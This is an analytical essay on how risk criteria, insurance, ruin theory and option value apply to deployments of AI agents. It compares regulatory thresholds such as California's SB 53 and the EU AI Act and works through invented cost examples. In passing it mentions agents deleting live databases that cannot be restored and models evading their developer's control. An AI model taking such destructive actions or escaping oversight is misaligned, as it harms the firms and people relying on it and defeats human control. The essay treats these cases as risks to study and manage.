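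Defenders of criterion lines mostly give practical reasons. HSE acknowledged the method's drawbacks but found it helpful "in the absence of much else". TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* argues that the lines show clearly how frequency relates to accident size, and that a steep line favours designs with less potential for mass deaths. Neither argument removes the inconsistency, but it does less harm if inspectors use the line for screening, as HSE's guidance did when it used rough estimates to decide how detailed an operator's analysis had to be. A plant that wrongly fails such a screening only needs a closer look, but a wrong pass is more serious, and owners who can choose how to divide up their sites have an incentive to get one.

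### Per deployment, per developer or per country

What counts as one activity is particularly hard to define for AI agents. HSE applied its criterion to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A company's AI agents, however, may run in thousands of places at once.

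Suppose each deployment of an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an accident that kills 50 people, and these accidents are independent. The country has three developers with 1,000 such deployments each.

| The limit applies to | Frequency of accidents that kill 50 | Compared with 1 in 5,000 per year |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment | 1 in 1 million per year | 200 times below the limit |
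| One developer | 1 in 1,000 per year | 5 times above |
| The country | 1 in 333 per year | 15 times above |

The agents are equally safe in all three rows. If the limit applied to each deployment, 5,000 deployments could each just meet it and together cause an average of one such accident a year. A firm could also split a deployment that failed the test into ten smaller ones that passed. If the limit applied to the whole country, somebody would have to divide it among the deployments. An equal share would allow each of the 3,000 deployments one accident in 15 million years, and every new deployment would reduce the others' shares.

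If the deployments share one defect and all fail together, as in the common-cause failures described earlier, the developer instead faces a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 50,000 deaths. Under a line with slope −1, the risk is still five times the limit, because the expected toll is still 0.05 deaths per year. Under the Dutch formula, the risk would be 2,500 times the limit if the accidents were separate and 2.5 million times the limit if they all happened at once. Neither country meant its line for AI or for accidents of this size, but in this example the choice of slope matters a great deal when thousands of copies can fail together.

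Other industries have had to choose units too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The same limit per tool call would be far too lax for AI agents, because with a billion calls a day it would allow one catastrophe a day.

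### A size without a frequency

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

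On an F-N plot, this definition is a vertical line at 50, whereas HSE's criterion is a point because it includes a frequency. HSE also chose 50, but counted only deaths. The word "material" suggests that extremely unlikely events don't count, but the law gives no number, so developers could disagree about whether a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 is material.

The list of causes also excludes some accidents. If an agent mistakenly sent a chemical plant a command that killed 60 people, the accident might fall outside the definition, because the listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft.

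The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, set a higher minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with a definition much like California's, including its figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. On a frequency–severity plot, this moved New York's threshold to the left but kept it a vertical line, because it still depends on severity and not on frequency.

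The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold. A "serious incident" under the act can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of certain fundamental-rights obligations. It can also be a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, a literal reading leaves out a three-day blackout if engineers then restore the whole grid, unless the blackout also kills someone or does other serious harm.

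It is difficult to tell soon after an incident whether the harm is irreversible. Once the reporting duty applies, a provider of a high-risk AI system must report a disruption of this kind within two days of becoming aware of it. PocketOS waited about three days to learn that its data was recoverable. However, the act allows an incomplete first report, so a provider could describe the loss as possibly irreversible and correct the report later.

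The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns much larger accidents. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI uses several tests to decide which kinds of risk to track. One is whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that it would be sudden or that no feasible measure could repair it. Sudden harm can therefore meet this test even if people could later repair it.

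| Rule | Size | Frequency | Does irreversibility matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2001 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year | No |
| Dutch orientation value | 10 or more deaths | 10⁻³/N² per year | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | None | No |
| EU AI Act, harm to people | One death or serious harm to health | None | No |
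| EU AI Act, infrastructure | "Serious" disruption, with no unit | None | Yes, required |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Yes, as one of two alternatives |

If an analyst draws separate curves for recoverable and irreversible harm, the EU's infrastructure rule applies only to the irreversible curve, while California's definition applies to the two combined. The analyst can't plot the EU rule as a line until someone decides how many hours of outage or how many affected customers make a disruption serious.

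A duty to report accidents can depend on their size alone, because nobody needs to estimate the probability of an accident that has already happened. Deciding whether to release an agent also requires considering how likely an accident is. Almost any widely used agent has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so a developer that treated a vertical line as an absolute limit could release almost nothing. In practice the developer has to choose an acceptable probability, and these rules don't specify one.

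### The case for explicit risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI want regulators and companies to make that choice openly. A risk threshold, such as the British criterion, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. AI companies more often use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company must add safeguards. For example, a company might require stronger security for a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

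They argue mainly that a risk threshold directly limits the harm to society, while a capability is only an indirect sign of that harm. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. If the company sets the limit before it knows the estimate, it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. And since a limit on risk doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, regulators wouldn't have to rewrite it whenever better safeguards appeared.

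Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risk is extremely hard. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that regulators would have to decide which consequences its developer is responsible for. Companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

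For these reasons they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. This is similar to using F-N lines for screening.

Suppose a developer's agents run maintenance at 1,000 chemical plants, and each plant has one situation a year in which a wrong command would kill 50 people. If the British limit applied to the developer as a whole, the agents could make at most one such mistake in 5,000 years, or one in 5 million of these situations. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15 million tests without a failure. A separate safety device that stops 999 of every 1,000 wrong commands would raise the permitted error rate to 1 in 5,000, and showing that would take about 15,000 tests. The developer could then set its capability threshold at that level and keep agents that haven't passed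 the tests away from the controls. The calculation assumes that the device and the agent don't fail for the same reason, and that the tests resemble real situations.

Developers rarely do this kind of calculation. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that they mostly define acceptable risk by capability thresholds instead of by the likelihood and severity of harm. Some companies connect a threshold to a scenario, but usually to show that the harm is possible, without estimating its probability. Companies may also respond differently to the same threshold, with one deciding not to release a model and another adding safeguards.

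The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a frequency–severity plot. Ziosi and colleagues report that it calls for risk estimates from developers, and its examples include a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. Such an estimate would form a box on the plot, which a regulator could compare with a limit line if one existed. Developers can also use verbal ratings such as "moderate", which have the weaknesses of a risk matrix. The code requires a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that stop working, but companies' policies often lack one.

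Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then grow without anyone noticing. If a rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can reach 6.7 times its starting level after 20 releases, even though every release met the rule. A fixed line on the frequency–severity plot would show the increase.

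They also found that companies usually assess each type of risk separately and seldom explain how they judge the total. If a company accepted five independent risks of an accident with 50 deaths, each at 1 in 5,000 a year, the combined frequency would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, and nobody would have decided whether that total was acceptable.

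## Choosing between many small failures and one unrecoverable loss

Since AI rules set no frequency limits, a firm that deploys an agent must decide for itself how many small failures it would accept to avoid one very large loss. In an invented example, a firm can run the same agent in two configurations. Configuration A gives the agent narrow permissions, so it leaves 1,000 tasks a year half finished, and staff repair each failure for $200. Configuration B gives it broad permissions, which reduces these failures to 100 a year but adds a 1 in 500 chance each year that the agent destroys data nobody can restore, at a cost of $50 million.

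| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable failures per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost of repairs per year | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly chance of the $50 million loss | None | 1 in 500 |
| Expected cost of that loss per year | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected total per year | $200,000 | $120,000 |

On average, B costs $80,000 a year less. It saves $180,000 a year on repairs, so it stays cheaper unless the yearly chance of the $50 million loss rises above 0.0036 ($180,000 ÷ $50 million), or about 1 in 278.

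Under B, though, one year in 500 costs about $50 million and the rest cost about $20,000, so no year costs the average of $120,000. Under A, if the failures are independent, 95% of years cost between about $188,000 and $212,000.

### When the firm can't survive the loss

Suppose the firm has $10 million of capital, so the large loss would bankrupt it. The chance that this happens within 20 years is 1 − (499/500)^20, or 3.9%. Within 50 years it is 9.5%.

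For a large group of firms, the average is a good guide. If 500 firms run B, about one suffers the large loss in a typical year, and the group's total cost averages $60 million, or $120,000 per firm. A single firm can't get the same result by running B for 500 years, because it has to stop at its first large loss and never gets the cheap years that would have made up for it. Averages can therefore mislead anyone who faces ruin, meaning a loss after which they can't continue.

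Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, have a theory of ruin that dates from 1903. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg proposed the basic model, and Harald Cramér republished and developed his work in the 1930s. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, an insurer starts with a reserve u, receives a steady income of c per year, and pays for losses that arrive independently at a constant average rate:

reserve after t years = u + ct − total losses so far

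Ruin occurs if the reserve falls below zero. If the income only equals the expected losses, ruin is certain sooner or later, because a long enough run of bad luck will exhaust any reserve. If the income is higher, the insurer may survive forever. For losses that follow an exponential distribution, in which losses many times the average are extremely rare, the formula is

chance of eventual ruin = e^(−θu/((1+θ)m)) ÷ (1+θ)

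Here m is the average loss and θ is the margin by which income exceeds expected losses. The important quantity is u/m, the number of average losses the reserve could pay for.

Suppose the firm sets aside $250,000 a year for failures. Under A, this is 25% more than the expected cost. If the firm starts with a $10,000 reserve, enough for 50 average failures, and repair costs vary around $200 as the formula assumes, the chance of eventual ruin is about 1 in 28,000. Under B, the same $250,000 is more than twice the expected cost, but the firm's whole $10 million would cover only a fifth of the large loss. After repairs, the reserve would grow by about $230,000 a year and take 174 years to reach $50 million. The chance of a large loss before then is 29%.

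When losses have heavier tails, adding to the reserve lowers the chance of ruin much more slowly. If the mean loss is infinite, as some studies suggest it is for cyber losses, no income is high enough to prevent eventual ruin.

### Does ruin change the decision?

An investor who owns small shares in hundreds of firms like this one could reasonably prefer B despite the risk of ruin. Suppose the firm earns $2 million a year before the cost of failures. Over 20 years, it earns about $36 million under A. Under B, it earns $38.4 million on average, after subtracting the capital and future profits that bankruptcy would destroy.

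A founder whose savings are all in the firm can't spread the risk this way, and neither can most customers. The firm can pay at most $10 million of the $50 million loss, so other people bear the remaining $40 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls firms without enough assets to pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof" and notes that this gives them less reason to be careful. If the owners count only their own capital, B costs them an average of $40,000 a year instead of $120,000, so limited liability makes the more dangerous configuration look even better to them.

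| How someone might count the large loss | Amount | B is cheaper if the yearly chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owners' capital | $10 million | 1 in 56 |
| Everyone's financial losses | $50 million | 1 in 278 |
| Financial losses, doubled because they cause ruin | $100 million | 1 in 556 |

At the assumed chance of 1 in 500, the two configurations are equally good if the large loss counts as $90 million. Someone who prefers A must therefore think the loss does at least $40 million of harm beyond its financial cost. That would be hard to justify for a firm that sells office furniture and whose customers can go to a competitor, but much easier if the lost data were a large hospital's only medical records.

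### When insurance restores the average

If a firm can share the risk, it can benefit from B's lower average cost without facing ruin. Suppose 500 firms run B, their losses are independent, and they agree to pay for one another's large losses. In any year, the group has a 37% chance of no large loss, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. A fund of $250 million could pay for five, which would be enough in all but about one year in 1,700. Each firm's share of the fund would be $500,000, whereas a firm on its own would need $50 million to cover a large loss.

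Each firm's share of the expected loss is $100,000 a year. An insurer would charge more to pay its staff and investors, but B is still cheaper than A if the premium is below $180,000. Insurance is therefore a convincing answer to the argument from ruin when losses are independent and of a known size.

A shared fund fails if the losses have a common cause. If one defect in a model that all 500 firms use makes them lose their data at the same time, the total loss is $25 billion, and the fund could pay only 1% of it. The expected loss per firm is still $100,000 a year, but collecting $25 billion from the 500 firms at that rate would take 500 years. If a loss threatened a whole society, there might be nobody outside it to share the cost.

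Insurance can also make the loss more likely, because a fully insured firm has less reason to prevent it. If its managers stopped checking the agent's work and the yearly chance doubled to 1 in 250, B would cost $220,000 a year on average, which is more than A. Insurers can reduce this risk by leaving part of each loss to the customer, charging careless firms more or requiring customers to follow safety rules. Trout reports that these measures have worked in some industries, while in others insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or accepted safety checks that were only paperwork. He thinks insurance could make the developers of the most advanced AI safer overall, but only if governments require it and design the requirement carefully. Trout works for an AI insurer, which he says did not fund the research.

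A firm may also be unable to buy enough insurance. Trout notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Even if an insurer covered the first $5 million of the loss, the remaining $45 million would bankrupt the firm. It would need more than $40 million of cover to survive.

Insurance also can't restore the data, so a separate backup that the agent can't reach might be better value. If the backup reduced the yearly chance of an unrecoverable loss from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, it would save $90,000 a year on average and lower the 20-year chance of ruin from 3.9% to 0.4%.

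### How long a safe record would have to be

All of these calculations depend on the chance of the large loss, which the firm can't measure by watching its own agent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. If p were any higher, a record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time.

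The firm would need about 3 × 278, or 833, deployment-years without the loss to rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 278. Fifty firms that pooled their records would need nearly 17 years. One year's log of A is enough to estimate its yearly cost to within about 6%.

A single firm that goes ten years without a large loss can rule out only chances of such a loss above about 26% a year. If the true chance were 1% a year, B would cost an average of $520,000 a year, far more than A. Yet 90% of firms would have no large loss in their first ten years, and their managers might conclude that B was safe.

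A long trial could also give the wrong impression when B really is cheaper. If the true annual chance of a large loss is 1 in 500, the firms would have an 81% chance of at least one such loss in 833 deployment-years. After one loss, they would need about 1,320 deployment-years in total to rule out a chance of 1 in 278, and they would already have lost $50 million.

The deployment-years must also be independent. If 833 firms use the same model for one year, and a flaw in it would affect them all at once, their combined record is only one year of evidence about that flaw. If the provider replaces the model, the old record may not apply to the new one.

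The firm can learn faster by testing the separate steps that lead to the loss. Suppose it already knows that the agent deletes the firm's live database about once in ten years, and that the data can't be recovered only if the backup also fails. The yearly chance of the large loss is below 1 in 278 if the backup fails in fewer than 1 in 28 cases. By the rule of three, about 83 test restores without a failure would show this, which would take less than three months at one a night. The calculation assumes that the deletion can't damage the backup too, as it appeared to do at PocketOS, so the firm would have to test that separately.

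### The value of waiting

Waiting for such tests can be worthwhile even for a firm that could easily afford the loss. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974. They used the example of choosing between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging, which Sunstein (2008) describes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. If the forest may turn out to be more valuable than anyone yet knows, logging it now has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to decide later with better information. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a planned ring road that threatened public forests around Paris.

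Suppose an agent offers to purge a firm's old records. There is a 0.9 chance that nobody needs them, in which case purging gains 10, in thousands of dollars, through lower storage costs. Otherwise the firm loses 80. The expected value of purging now is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1

A manager who only compared purging now with keeping the records forever would purge them. But suppose that within a month, the firm could find out whether anyone needs them. The delay would reduce the gain from 10 to 9, and the firm would purge only if the records were useless:

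0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

Waiting is therefore worth 7.1 more. It avoids an expected loss of 8 and gives up an expected 0.9 in savings.

This argument relies entirely on averages and doesn't assume any special dislike of risk, as Fisher (1997) emphasises in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. He gives a general formula for the value of the information:

value of information = average of the best results − best of the average results

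The first term is the average value when the firm can choose the better action in each case, which is 8.1. The second term applies if the firm learns nothing during the month and has to choose one action for both cases. Purging is then worth an average of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 80 = 0.1, and keeping the records is worth 0, so the second term is 0.1. The information is worth 8.1 − 0.1 = 8. This value can never be negative, because a firm that learns more can still take the action it would have taken without the information.

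Purging immediately would still be better if the delay reduced the gain from 10 to below about 1.1. It would also be better if the firm couldn't learn anything while it waited, since 1 is more than 0.1. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise says that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision maker did. This is reasonable for the old records, because the firm can ask its staff whether they need them, but less reasonable for a new agent, because the firm may learn little about the agent's mistakes until it uses the agent. A trial on a copy of the data would let the firm learn without risking the originals. The firm could also hide the old records for a month before deleting them, and restore them if someone complained.

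Economists have also debated how widely the argument applies when the choice isn't all or nothing, for example when a firm can purge any fraction of its records. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that uncertainty favours keeping options open in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but finds that there can be exceptions when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

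Few researchers have measured how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered less than ordinary questions about the forests' value, such as how to count their benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an American lake, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what they would pay on average. These results differ too much, and their subjects are too unlike software, to suggest a standard allowance for the value of waiting in decisions about agents.

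### When small failures matter more

Frequent small failures do more harm overall when tails are thin. If B's large loss were $5 million instead of $50 million, B would cost $30,000 a year on average, and choosing A would cost $170,000 a year more to prevent a loss the firm could survive.

Small failures can also cause ruin. Suppose another firm has $1 million of capital and earns $100,000 a year before the cost of failures. Under A, it loses $100,000 a year and runs out of money after ten years. Under B, it earns $80,000 in a normal year and has a 98% chance of avoiding a large loss over those ten years.

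Small irreversible harms can also add up. Suppose 20 of A's 1,000 yearly failures each reveal one customer's private details to a stranger. If 1,000 firms use A for 20 years, those failures expose 400,000 people. The same firms would have about 40 large losses under B. If each exposed 10,000 people, the total would also be 400,000. Newspapers would probably report only the large losses, but a person whose medical history leaks may suffer just as much in either case.

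Gradual losses are also easy to overlook. If an agent permanently deletes 1% of the remaining useful records in an archive each year, 39% will be gone after 50 years, but the deletions in any single year might not seem worth investigating.

Some of A's small failures might also lead to the large loss, a possibility the comparison excluded by assuming that staff can always repair them. If 1 repair in 100,000 failed and led to a $50 million loss, A would have about a 1% chance of that loss each year, five times B's. To match B's chance of 1 in 500, no more than 1 repair in 500,000 could fail this way. By the rule of three, the firm would need 1.5 million repairs without a disaster to show this, which would take 1,500 years. Checking the agent's permissions is much easier, because an agent that can edit only draft documents can't destroy the customer database, however often it fails.

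### Minor failures as warnings

In 1931, Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated from more than 75,000 accident reports that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich claimed that minor accidents were closely related to major ones, and that preventing minor accidents would also reduce major ones. In 1966, Frank Bird used 1.7 million reports to propose a new triangle, with one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses.

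If the same ratio applied to both configurations, A would have ten times as many disasters as B, because it has ten times as many small failures. But Heinrich's triangle is a frequency–severity curve with only three points, and different activities have different curves. A 1991 study of work in confined spaces, such as tanks, found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl reported in 2010 that Heinrich's ratios held in the oil and gas industry only for large datasets covering many kinds of work. They also found that deaths had stopped falling over the previous five to eight years, although minor accidents had fallen considerably. Nobody can check Heinrich's original figures, because his files are lost.

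Even a stable ratio wouldn't prove that preventing minor accidents prevents major ones. If a factory puts non-slip mats on its stairs, it will have fewer sprained ankles but just as many explosions. A fix reduces both kinds of accident only if they share a cause. For example, if an agent often confuses the test database with the live one, most of these mistakes may only waste a few minutes, but fixing the confusion could also prevent a disaster.

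BP made the mistake of judging its risk of a major accident by its record of minor injuries. On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. After an urgent recommendation from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP formed and funded the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel. It found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and dangerous leaks. Those rates had improved, which gave the company a "false sense of confidence". The panel added that other companies had also used injury rates in this way.

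BP's reporting system also combined data from different refineries, so senior managers could no longer see each refinery's results. The panel warned that a long period without a major accident doesn't necessarily mean all is well, and may make people complacent. An executive who compared the two configurations only by number of failures would make a similar mistake, because switching from A to B would look like a 90% improvement.

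The panel's findings don't mean that companies should ignore minor events. BP had overdue equipment inspections, and its auditors had repeatedly found the same problems. The panel also believed that BP's refineries probably underreported near misses. These problems were more relevant to explosions than cuts and falls were. For B, the equivalent warnings would include failed test restores, databases without a separate backup, and cases where a permission check stopped the agent from deleting live data. A rise in any of these should worry the firm even if the total number of failures is falling.

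### Precaution has irreversible costs too

The legal scholar Sunstein objects that "irreversible" is ambiguous, because whether a harm fits the word depends on how people describe it. Every act is irreversible if the description includes the time it took. Calling A's failures recoverable leaves out repair time, which can be substantial. If each repair takes two hours, the 900 additional failures under A take 1,800 hours a year to repair, roughly one full-time job.

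Sunstein distinguishes two useful meanings of "irreversible". In the first, restoring what was lost is impossible or extremely difficult. He treats this as one part of how serious a harm is, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly a reason for special precautions. Economists more often mean a sunk cost, which is money or effort that can't be recovered once spent. Precautions can also be irreversible in this second sense. A country that replaces its coal plants to limit climate change can't recover the cost if the danger turns out to be small, and if it replaces them with nuclear plants, it takes on other lasting risks. Sunstein concludes that decision makers usually face several irreversibilities rather than one.

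He argues that people have to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on every side, and he still thinks the permanent losses from climate change justify greater investment in cutting emissions.

The same problem affects the decision about the old records, because a thief might steal them while the firm waits, and the firm couldn't make them private again. Waiting was worth 7.1 more than purging immediately. If a leak would cost 80, waiting is still better unless the chance of a leak during that month exceeds about 9%. If the records contain medical histories and a leak would cost 7,100, a 0.1% chance is enough to cancel the advantage. A rule that always favours keeping data would therefore be wrong for some firms.

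Sunstein also discusses losses that money can't adequately represent. People who mourn an extinct species mean more than that it was worth a large sum. A family might feel the same about its only photographs of a dead relative. The $50 million figure for B's large loss may leave out something of this kind, and raising it to $90 million wouldn't necessarily fix that. But Sunstein says that this way of thinking about irreversible harm doesn't by itself recommend any particular policy, so it doesn't settle how much a firm should spend to prevent such a loss.

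Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to keep options open while new information arrives. Choosing A costs the invented firm an average premium of $80,000 a year, or $1.6 million over 20 years, which it couldn't recover if it later learned that B had been safe. The firm could instead use A only during the three months of backup tests, at an average premium of about $20,000, and switch to B if the tests succeed.
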